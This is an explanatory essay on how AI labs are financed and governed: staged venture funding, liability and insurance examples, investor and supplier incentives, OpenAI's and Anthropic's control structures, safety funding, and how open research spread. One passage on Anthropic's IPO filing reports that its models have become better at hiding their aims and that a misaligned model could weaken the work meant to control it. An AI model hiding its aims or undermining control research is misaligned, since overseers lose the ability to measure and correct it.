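Because investors can't pick winners in advance, they invest in rounds, funding each new round only if the company has met the expectations set at the previous one. Kerr and colleagues explain the value of this *staged financing* with a simple example. A project costs $110 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $10 billion. On average it loses $10 million, so nobody should fund it outright. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a good result, and that after a good result the project has a 10% chance of success. An investor who sees a good result can expect a profit of $890 million (10% of $10 billion, less $110 million). Since good results come one time in ten, the test is worth paying for if it costs less than $89 million.

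In finance, an *option* is a right to do something without a duty to do it. *Venture Capital as Portfolios of Compound Options* (Hillenbrand and Stafford, 2025) treats each funding round as the purchase of an option to pay for the next one. Options are worth more when the future is more uncertain. Suppose that continuing with a company will cost $100 million next year. If the company is certain to be worth $100 million then, the right to continue is worth nothing. If it is equally likely to be worth nothing or $200 million, the investor continues only in the good case, so the right is worth $50 million on average.

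Staging sets the company a series of deadlines, because it has to impress investors again before its money runs out, often within two years. Its staff therefore have good reason to work on things investors can see, such as sales, users and test scores. A safety problem that will appear in three years may not affect the next round. But staging could also make a company more careful. Investors could refuse the next payment until a model had passed safety tests, though they have a financial reason to do so only if an unsafe model would cost them money. They can also abandon a bad project sooner than a government that has promised it to voters.

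### A careful plan and a fast plan

If an AI company caused damage, its investors would often not lose much, because of *limited liability*. Under this rule, shareholders can lose the money they invested in a company but do not have to pay its debts. Without it, few people would buy shares in a business they did not run. But if a company does more damage than it can pay for, the victims or the taxpayer bear the rest.

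Suppose a start-up can choose between two plans that cost the same. The careful plan has a 60% chance of making the company worth $300 million and otherwise leaves it worth nothing. The fast plan has a 10% chance of making it worth $3 billion, a 10% chance of doing $2 billion of harm to other people, and an 80% chance of failing harmlessly.

| Average result | Careful plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
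| Value to investors | 60% × $300 million = $180 million | 10% × $3 billion = $300 million |
| Harm to others | none | 10% × $2 billion = $200 million |
| Value to society | $180 million | $100 million |

The fast plan is worth $120 million more than the careful one to investors, but $80 million less to society. A bank would prefer the careful plan because it would get the same repayment from a $300 million company as from a $3 billion one, and the careful plan gives it a 60% chance of being repaid rather than 10%.

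If the company had to pay for all the harm, the fast plan would be worth only $100 million to investors, and they would choose the careful one. Any payment above $1.2 billion would be enough to change their choice, since a 10% chance of paying $1.2 billion cancels the fast plan's $120 million advantage. But a start-up that has just caused a disaster is unlikely to have $1.2 billion. If it has $200 million left, the threat of a lawsuit reduces the fast plan's average value by only $20 million, to $280 million, which is still $100 million more than the careful plan's.

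Compulsory insurance avoids this problem because the company pays before anything goes wrong. A fair premium for $2 billion of cover would be $200 million under the fast plan and nothing under the careful one. But the insurer has to distinguish the two plans. If it charges every company $100 million, the fast plan is worth $200 million to investors and the careful plan $80 million. The difference is still $120 million, and the careful company pays for the fast company's risk.

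So far the example leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If customers gain a dollar for every dollar that investors do, the fast plan is worth $400 million to society ($600 million less $200 million of harm) and the careful plan $360 million, so investors are right to prefer the fast plan. The fast plan is better for society whenever customers gain more than about 67 cents for each dollar of company value. Under Choi and colleagues' liability rule, if customers gain as much as investors, the company should pay half of the harm, or $1 billion, and investors still choose the fast plan. If customers gain only half as much, the company should pay two thirds, and investors switch to the careful plan. In both cases, investors choose the plan that is better for society.

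The investors' preference also depends on the fast plan's chance of reaching $3 billion. If that chance were below 6%, they would choose the careful plan even without any liability.

### What venture capital adds to invention

A system that lets investors take such risks may still be worth having if it produces enough inventions. *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation* (Kortum and Lerner, 2000) compared venture funding and patents in 20 American industries over three decades. Industries with more venture capital produced more patents, but investors may simply have gone where inventors already had good ideas. Kortum and Lerner therefore used a 1979 policy change that made it easier for pension funds to invest in venture capital. This change brought in extra money for reasons unrelated to new ideas, so a matching rise in patents suggests that the money itself had an effect.

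"Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation" estimated that venture capital may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations between 1983 and 1992, though it averaged less than 3% of research and development spending. According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows technology policy, the paper also concluded that a venture dollar seemed about three times as effective at producing patents as a dollar of ordinary corporate research. Patents are an imperfect measure, partly because a start-up may patent an idea to impress investors when an established company would have kept it secret. Still, this is better evidence of venture capital's effect on innovation than the fame of a few companies it backed.

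*Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) is more cautious. It argues that venture capital suits only a narrow range of technologies, that a small number of investors decide where much of the money goes, and that venture firms have become less strict in overseeing the companies they back. Kerr and colleagues' paper shows how narrow the range was in 2010, when information technology took 51% of American venture money and the life sciences took another 27%. Decisions about where the money goes have since become very concentrated. In the first quarter of 2026, five firms raised 73.1% of the money limited partners committed to American venture funds, according to PitchBook (2026), a company that tracks private investment.

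The amount of money available also affects which ideas get funded. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004. Start-ups were more likely to go bankrupt if many others received their first funding in the same quarter. The chance of bankruptcy was 20% for start-ups funded in a quarter at the 25th percentile for the number of first fundings, and 35% at the 75th percentile.

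Start-ups funded in hot quarters failed more often, but their successes were also bigger, which suggests that investors were backing riskier ideas, not just worse ones. Among start-ups that reached the stock market, those funded in a fairly busy quarter were worth about $54 million more when they listed than those funded in a fairly quiet one. Start-ups from hot quarters also filed more patents, and later patents cited those patents more often. The most experienced investors also shifted towards riskier ideas, and only they seemed to get the larger successes.

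To check whether money was the cause, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at how much buyout funds had raised one to two years earlier. Buyout funds purchase established companies, often old manufacturers, so their fund-raising should have little to do with new inventions. But pension funds tend to increase their investments in buyout and venture funds together. When venture money rose for this reason, start-ups still became riskier, and the effect was larger than in the simple comparison. The method would fail if whatever led pension funds to invest more also led inventors to take more risks a year or two later.

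In this research, "risky" means likely to lose investors' money, not dangerous to the public. A hot market may fund both a harmless dating app that fails and a dangerous AI system that makes a fortune. The study does support the idea that abundant money gives unproven ideas a better chance, whether or not anyone has examined their effects on other people.

### Who paid for the AI labs

The early backers of the frontier labs were often not typical venture funds. DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, got early money from Peter Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, but also from Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Musk and Tallinn were worried about AI and wanted to watch it closely. Donors promised OpenAI $1 billion when it started as a nonprofit. When it first took investment in 2019, its backers included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder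 of LinkedIn. Microsoft then invested $1 billion. Tallinn led Anthropic's first round, of $124 million, in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and also gave money to AI safety research, led its $580 million round the next year.

Unlike the investors in the two-plan example, several of these people cared about harm to others. Their money may have made the labs more careful, but it also helped create three of the main competitors in the race. Most of the underlying science came from universities and Google, not from venture funding. Investors mainly paid to develop it on a much larger scale.

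The sums have grown much larger since then. The table shows worldwide venture investment in all industries, as counted by two organisations with slightly different methods. Crunchbase's numbers come from Reuters' *Anthropic Hogged Q3 AI Venture Funding* (2025) and from *How much money is going into AI* on AIAIAI.FYI, a site that collects investment data. The accounting firm KPMG's numbers come from its *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) and from Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026).

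| Quarter | Venture investment worldwide | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $92 billion | Crunchbase |
| July to September 2025 | $97 billion | Crunchbase |
| October to December 2025 | $128.6 billion | KPMG |
| January to March 2026 | $330.9 billion | KPMG |
| April to June 2026 | $205 billion | Crunchbase |
| July to September 2026 | $170.9 billion | KPMG |

AI companies received about 46% of venture funding in the third quarter of 2025. In the United States, they received 86% in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). American start-ups raised $267.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026) reports, and $195.6 billion of that went to five companies. In all of 2010, American venture firms invested $22 billion in 2,749 companies.

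Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's 2013 findings on hot venture markets may not apply to the present boom. They measured how hot a market was by the number of start-ups receiving their first funding. Venture funding in 2026 is the highest ever in dollars, reaching $698 billion in nine months, but the number of deals fell by 23%, according to Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*. Small, varied experiments make a venture boom useful, and a few huge investments in companies that already have billions in revenue do not provide them.

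### When "venture-funded" stopped being accurate

Large technology companies also pay for AI directly, mostly by building data centres. Their capital spending has exceeded private funding for AI companies in some periods but not others. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together made capital investments of $376.1 billion in 2025, according to AIAIAI.FYI, while AI companies raised $211 billion privately. In the first half of 2026, private funding was higher, at roughly $385 billion against the four companies' $295 billion. From July to September, the four companies spent $201.9 billion, more than venture investment across all industries.

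The comparison is also rough. Company accounts do not separate AI data centres from others, and the same dollar can appear on both sides. If Amazon invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic uses the money to rent Amazon's computers, Amazon may spend the rent on another data centre.

"Venture-funded" no longer describes frontier AI developers well, given who now owns and funds them. Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits, and Anthropic and SpaceX now have public shareholders. Only OpenAI still raises money in private rounds, and Microsoft, its main backer for years, is not a venture fund.

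This changes the two-plan example, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for $2 billion of harm. The threat of a lawsuit should therefore influence Google more than it influences a start-up. Limited liability still matters for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Public shareholders have no ten-year deadline either, but they can sell at any time, and their influence depends on who controls the company.

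### Investors who are also suppliers

Some of the labs' largest investors also sell them chips or computing power. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, supplied by data centers that use Nvidia's chips. Critics call such deals circular because some of the money returns to the investor as sales.

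Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on the maker's chips, and those chips cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker has spent $3 billion in cash on a $10 billion stake, so it can afford to pay more for the stake than an ordinary investor would. This advantage exists only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. When chips are scarce, the maker could have sold them to another buyer for $10 billion, so the stake costs it the full amount.

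Investment from suppliers of computing power lets AI labs grow faster than they could on money from investors who care only about the labs' profits. A supplier also earns more when the lab buys more, so it has a reason to oppose a pause in training, though it could still sell chips for safety research. If the lab fails, the supplier loses both its stake and a major customer, so trouble can spread quickly between companies.

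### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, more slowly than before. Hof (2026) reported in *AI safety and financing worries multiply but everyone's still racing full speed* that the slowdown might reduce the company's planned stock-market value from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. In the same week, worries about the debts of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, brought down the shares of similar companies and their suppliers. The heads of the chipmakers Intel and Broadcom warned that a shortage of capital was starting to slow AI's expansion as interest rates rose.

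The Nasdaq Composite, a share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Lenders also grew more careful. In early December, banks were struggling to sell on a $3.1 billion loan for AI chips, even with Nvidia's backing, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Yet Anthropic's record share offering went ahead two weeks after the November fall, so investors were still willing to fund the strongest labs.

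A fall in share prices does not have to end a venture boom, because venture funding is related to the stock market but does not simply follow it, as Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*. If funding did become scarce, new labs with unusual ideas would probably suffer first. In a separate paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors who expect little funding in later rounds choose less innovative companies. They could protect an innovative company by giving it more money at the start, but they would then lose much of the benefit of being able to stop funding it. An unproven approach to building safer AI would have the same difficulty as any other unproven idea.

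At the established labs, a funding drought might reduce safety work before it slowed development. Labs can't easily cancel their data centre contracts, but they can cut staff and research projects within weeks. For example, if a lab spent $900 million on training under fixed contracts and $100 million on safety research, losing 10% of its budget would force it to end its safety research entirely. A real lab has many other things to cut, but its models would keep improving on the chips it had already ordered. Progress would slow only later, when fewer new data centres opened, and safety researchers would then have more time.

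Microsoft's cuts in 2023 are a small warning that a company can reduce its work on AI ethics while putting more money into AI. It closed a team that worked on the ethics of its AI products as part of 10,000 job cuts, according to the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft was not short of money and had just made another large investment in OpenAI. It kept its central office for responsible AI, however, so the closure does not show that it gave up on safety.

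### Money for safety work

Nobody can say exactly how much the labs spend on safety, because they divide their budgets differently and much of the work also improves their products. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Their promises are also hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control AI much more capable than people. *Fortune* reported the next year that the team had never received that much.

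Funding for AI safety research outside the labs is tiny compared with private investment in AI. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, one of the largest donors in the field, offered about $40 million for technical safety research. Private investment in AI that year was $211 billion, more than 5,000 times as much. That ratio exaggerates the gap, since it leaves out safety spending by governments, other donors and the labs themselves, and much of the $211 billion went to companies that only build products on other people's models. Donor funding can also end suddenly. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the staff of its charitable fund resigned and warned that they might be unable to pay grants they had already promised, including some for AI safety.

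Venture investors will fund safety work when they can see who would buy it. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining what happens inside AI models, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic. A bank might pay for a tool that finds faults in its chatbot. Research that lowers everyone's risk of a disaster is a public good, so customers for it are harder to find. It depends mainly on donors, governments and what the labs choose to spend.

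## Investor control and the company structures meant to limit it

People often argue that investors make AI companies careless because investors want fast growth and can dismiss managers who refuse it or cut off the company's funding. If both claims are true, managers will not give up growth for safety, whatever they believe. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote company rules meant to deny investors this power over managers, so their histories are a good test of whether investors still have it.

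The first premise is true of most venture investors, because a few huge successes provide most of their returns. It is less clearly true of a pension fund with small stakes in many companies. Suppose the fund holds 5% of every listed company, including an AI lab that could rush out a model. The release would add $100 billion to the lab's value but cost other listed companies $150 billion, for example through cyberattacks. The fund would gain $5 billion and lose $7.5 billion, so it should want the lab to slow down. To make that happen, it would need to notice the connection and have enough votes to influence the lab.

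### OpenAI's nonprofit board

When OpenAI first took outside investment in 2019, its nonprofit board kept control of the new company, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Any profit above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap mattered only to investors who hoped for an enormous return, who are also the most likely to favour a gamble. For example, someone who has invested $10 million might compare a careful plan, with a 20% chance of returning $150 million, and a fast plan, with a 1% chance of returning $5 billion. Without a cap, the fast plan is worth more on average, at $50 million compared with $30 million. The cap would limit the investor's return to $1 billion, which reduces the fast plan's average to $10 million and leaves the careful plan's unchanged.

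On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Up to this point the rules had worked as written, since the board had removed a chief executive whom OpenAI's largest investor wanted to keep.

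Altman was back at OpenAI within a week of the board's vote to remove him. Microsoft had offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board.

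Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it could hire the staff, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. The employees had several reasons to sign the letter threatening to quit, including loyalty to Altman, anger at a board that would not explain itself, and their shares. Nobody can say which mattered most. The dispute was not clearly about safety either. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded that the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore good evidence that staff and investors can together defeat a board with full legal power, but weak evidence about what they would do if a board tried to stop a dangerous model.

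### The 2025 conversion

Investors later used funding conditions to push OpenAI to change its structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional company within two years. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a promised investment of $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. These terms are the clearest support for the claim that investors can deprive a lab of the money it needs if it refuses their demands.

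OpenAI proposed in December 2024 that its nonprofit give up control of the business, then dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation with no caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove all the directors. Microsoft received about 27%.

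A *public benefit corporation* is a profit-making company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, does not specify how much weight each should get. A decision is lawful if the directors were well informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something that some sensible people would approve. A lab's decision to delay a model for a year or to release it immediately would therefore probably be lawful.

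Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance shareholders' interests with those of other people, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must also report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. The public benefit form is most useful as a defence for directors. If shareholders complain that a delay cost them money, the directors can answer that the law required them to consider other people too. Directors of ordinary companies already have much of this freedom, though in Delaware they must usually seek the best price when they sell control of the company.

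OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general is stricter. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, and a committee of the Foundation can stop a release. But most of the Foundation's directors also joined the company's board, which makes it harder for one board to check the other. The agreement could also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure lowered OpenAI's share price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

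### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and it added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the Trust to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority in April 2026, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston.

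Critics doubted that the Trust could resist investors. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the labs' safety practices, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The share structure Anthropic adopted for its stock-market listing addresses part of that objection. The table is based on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

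| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, the founders and others | one per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | yes |
| F (a single share) | a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | none |
| T (a single share) | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes a majority of directors | none |
| E | employees other than the founders | certain limited matters | none |
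| N | mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | none, unless the law requires it | yes |

The founders own roughly 10% of the company (about 240 million shares each), but a special share lets them win any ordinary vote on which they agree. If most of them can't agree, the special share's votes follow those of the Class A holders, so the public would decide. The share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

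The Trust's power has no end date, but it is limited. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They therefore influence Claude mainly by choosing directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, look better suited to running a company well than to judging AI safety.

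In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit duty might put some investors off. On 17 November the company was planning to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day it set the price at $83 and the number at 980 million, about 6% of the company, which raised $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The price rose 17% on the first day of trading, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The strong demand could mean that investors accept the duty, or that they don't expect it to cost them much.

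### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares in America must describe the main risks to buyers. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, while Meta's had 15,600, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Anthropic lists the possibility that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says people inside the company share this concern. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards against misuse "are incomplete". Anthropic also warns that a disaster could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. That would limit what compulsory insurance could do about the worst risks.

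Anthropic plans to use AI to build better AI, and lists this among its risks. Its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, could therefore weaken the work meant to control it. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at hiding their aims, so it may get worse at measuring their alignment. Yet Mowshowitz calls using AI to build better AI, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that a November amendment added that the speed-up from AI might "imminently" meet a threshold in Anthropic's safety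 policy.

Anthropic is less direct about what it would sacrifice for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices, perhaps to sound like a normal business, and he takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development unless the rest of the industry does. The filing's most concrete example of a sacrifice is the dispute with the Pentagon, which labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was still fighting that label in court in October, and it warns that some customers may delay purchases or avoid the company.

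Critics object that none of this binds Anthropic. A risk section is a warning, and it helps protect the company if shareholders later sue. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing counts harms only when they might become costs to Anthropic. He wants a second document describing the harms to everyone else. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that critics from very different camps went further in a joint statement in November, accusing Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while quietly weakening its pledges.

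The main reply is that the founders' control matters more than the wording of the filing. Popular AI accepts that this control could protect long-term research from shareholders who want quicker profits, though it also leaves a few people in charge of decisions about safety. A founder with enough votes can keep an expensive project going for years against investors' wishes, as Mark Zuckerberg has done at Meta, where he holds most of the votes. In 2022, as Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value, an investor publicly urged him to cut staff and spend less on virtual reality. Meta soon cut 11,000 jobs, but its virtual-reality division lost $16 billion in 2023, up from about $14 billion the year before. Anthropic's founders could use their control to protect safety work, but nothing in the company's share structure requires them to.

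### Staff, suppliers and customers

Some pressures to grow don't depend on who has the votes. Labs pay their staff partly in shares, so a delay can cost employees money. If a researcher earns $400,000 a year and owns $4 million in shares, a delay that lowers the share price by 10% costs them as much as a year's salary. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens this motive without removing it. At the price after the first day of trading, each founder would lose about $470 million from a 10% fall, and the causes they support would lose almost $1.9 billion.

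Shares can also discourage staff from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them.

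A lab has to pay for the computing power it has contracted for, whether or not it slows down. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to pay about $895 billion over the next two decades. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, or about two thirds of its annual revenue at the July to September 2026 rate. Anthropic can't easily keep paying this for long unless it keeps growing or raising money.

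But the contracts don't oblige Anthropic to train new models. From July to September it spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which cost far more than its long-term supply and helped turn a profit into a $567 million operating loss. A short pause in some training might have saved money, because Anthropic could have used the chips used for it to serve customers and rented fewer expensive ones.

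Anthropic could lose customers during a longer delay. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. These customers can move their next task to a rival without waiting for a subscription to end. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter on customers who disliked some of its models and admired OpenAI's. Anthropic would face this pressure even if it had no outside shareholders.

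### The weakest premise

The claim that investors can replace managers is the weakest part of the argument, because ordinary investors can't vote out the chief executive of any of the five American frontier developers. Zuckerberg controls Meta, Google's two founders hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. The Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, and the Trust and the founders together choose all of Anthropic's.

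Investors' power to withhold money is more real, but it depends on how soon a company needs funding. OpenAI accepted conditions on its structure in order to raise billions. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and its listing raised another $79 billion before fees. Together these would cover computing bills of $45 billion a year for more than four years, assuming no revenue and no other costs.

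Managers who are safe from investors may still choose growth. In November, some Anthropic employees asked whether the company should stop training better models even if OpenAI carried on. Dario Amodei rejected the idea, saying that Anthropic could pace itself without doing itself harm, according to a *New York Times* article that Hashim and colleagues quote. No shareholder had forced him to reject it. But managers do sometimes give up growth for safety. Less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei delayed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. At a company like Anthropic, how much growth managers give up depends less on shareholders than on the founders' judgement of the danger and of what rivals will do.

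## How open research sped up AI, and why companies publish less

Universities and other companies had published many of the ideas that investors paid the labs to scale up, so the labs got those ideas for free. The labs now publish much less about how they make their own models. Economists who study science had a good explanation for both publishing and withholding research long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

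### Paying for knowledge with credit

Markets supply too little knowledge because it is a public good. Suppose a method costs $5 million to discover and would save each of 100 companies $1 million, or $100 million in total. If the other 99 can copy it, the discoverer saves only $1 million and ends up $4 million worse off, so no company looks for it. *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”* (David, 2003) explains that ideas are also hard to sell, because buyers want to know what they are getting before they pay and have little reason to pay once they know.

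A patent lets a discoverer charge everyone who uses the discovery, but some companies that would have benefited from it then go without. *Toward a new economics of science* (Dasgupta and David, 1994) analyses the system universities use instead. Governments and foundations pay researchers a salary even when their projects fail. Other researchers give credit to whoever makes a discovery first, and that credit brings promotion and prizes. Researchers have to publish to prove they were first, so they must share a discovery freely to be rewarded for it.

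Dasgupta and David argue that science and technology differ mainly in these rewards. A researcher who would publish a result at a university might keep it secret at a company.

When science rewards whoever publishes first, researchers who fear being beaten by a rival may rush their work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Teams deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when they collected their data and deposited the structure, and how well the structure fits the data. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures of proteins that nobody had solved before. They used facts known in advance, such as how many papers already discussed the protein, to predict how often researchers would cite each structure.

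They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this ranking with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to have two teams racing to finish them. Teams completed these structures more than two months faster, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

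The fall in quality does not seem to be just a result of important proteins being harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size barely changed the result, and the fall was smaller among government-funded groups whose job was to deposit many kinds of structure and who cared less about publishing. In a separate survey experiment, researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and made fewer quality checks.

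Later teams repaired most of the damage, usually by repeating the whole experiment at a cost of about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. Yet the advantage of being first was fairly small. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), they found that teams whose rivals published first received 21% fewer citations. So researchers who publish openly also race each other, and some cut corners for rewards much smaller than control of a market.

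### Four things that AI researchers shared

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton University published ImageNet, a collection of photographs that thousands of people working online had sorted and labelled. It grew to about 14 million images. From 2010 an annual contest gave every entrant the same 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a neural network whose five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most researchers in the field had preferred other methods, but a gap that large on a shared test was hard to dispute. The Toronto team published its design and code. Others built larger networks on the same data, and by 2015 a Microsoft team had cut the error rate to 3.6%.

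Free software made such experiments easier to run and to copy. Training a network requires calculating how a small change in each of the network's numbers would affect its error. Researchers once wrote much of the code for this themselves. PyTorch, which Facebook (now Meta) released in 2017, does the calculation automatically and runs it on graphics chips. Researchers can change a network's design in a few lines of code, or download another team's code and build on it. In 2020 OpenAI, one of Meta's competitors, made PyTorch its standard tool for training models.

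The transformer paper helped Google's competitors even more. Earlier language programs mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. Eight Google researchers published the design and code in June 2017, building on a technique called attention that a Montreal group had published in 2014. A year later OpenAI used a transformer in the first GPT model. Later GPT models powered ChatGPT, which threatened Google's search business.

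*Scaling laws* told companies what they would get for their money. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that a language model's loss, L, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls steadily as training compute, C, rises:

L is proportional to C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by only about 11%. But a lab could now use cheap training runs to forecast the result of an expensive one, which made it much easier to ask investors to fund the expensive run.

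Publication also exposed a mistake in OpenAI's paper, which had recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. In 2022 DeepMind showed that developers should increase training data as fast as model size, using about 20 tokens for each number in the model. Its Chinchilla model beat a model four times its size trained with the same compute. Meta drew on that result for its first Llama model the next year. Developers have since gone far past DeepMind's ratio, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent open-weight models used 20 times as much data for their size.

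These cases show that people built on what others had shared, but not how long they would have taken without it. Baidu researchers had published similar scaling curves in 2017, so if OpenAI had kept its own scaling results private, the field might have been delayed by only a year or two.

### How much methods matter, and how fast they spread

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 each year. Actual compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year. Together these make a 12-fold annual increase, with methods accounting for about two fifths of it on a logarithmic scale. The team attributed between 5% and 40% of the improvement in performance to methods. The division is partly arbitrary because some methods, including the transformer, save more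 compute in larger training runs.

New methods spread between labs within months, even when the inventor explains little. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI launched o1, the first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, several labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. OpenAI had hidden most of o1's reasoning and had not published how it built the model. But the launch showed other labs that such a model was possible, and David had observed two decades earlier that knowing something can be done is a large step towards doing it.

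The research firm SemiAnalysis sees a cycle in which a leading lab jumps ahead, rivals work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. Training time limits how fast rivals can catch up. Epoch AI estimates that even a lab that understood a new method on the day it was released might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

### Why profit-seeking companies published at all

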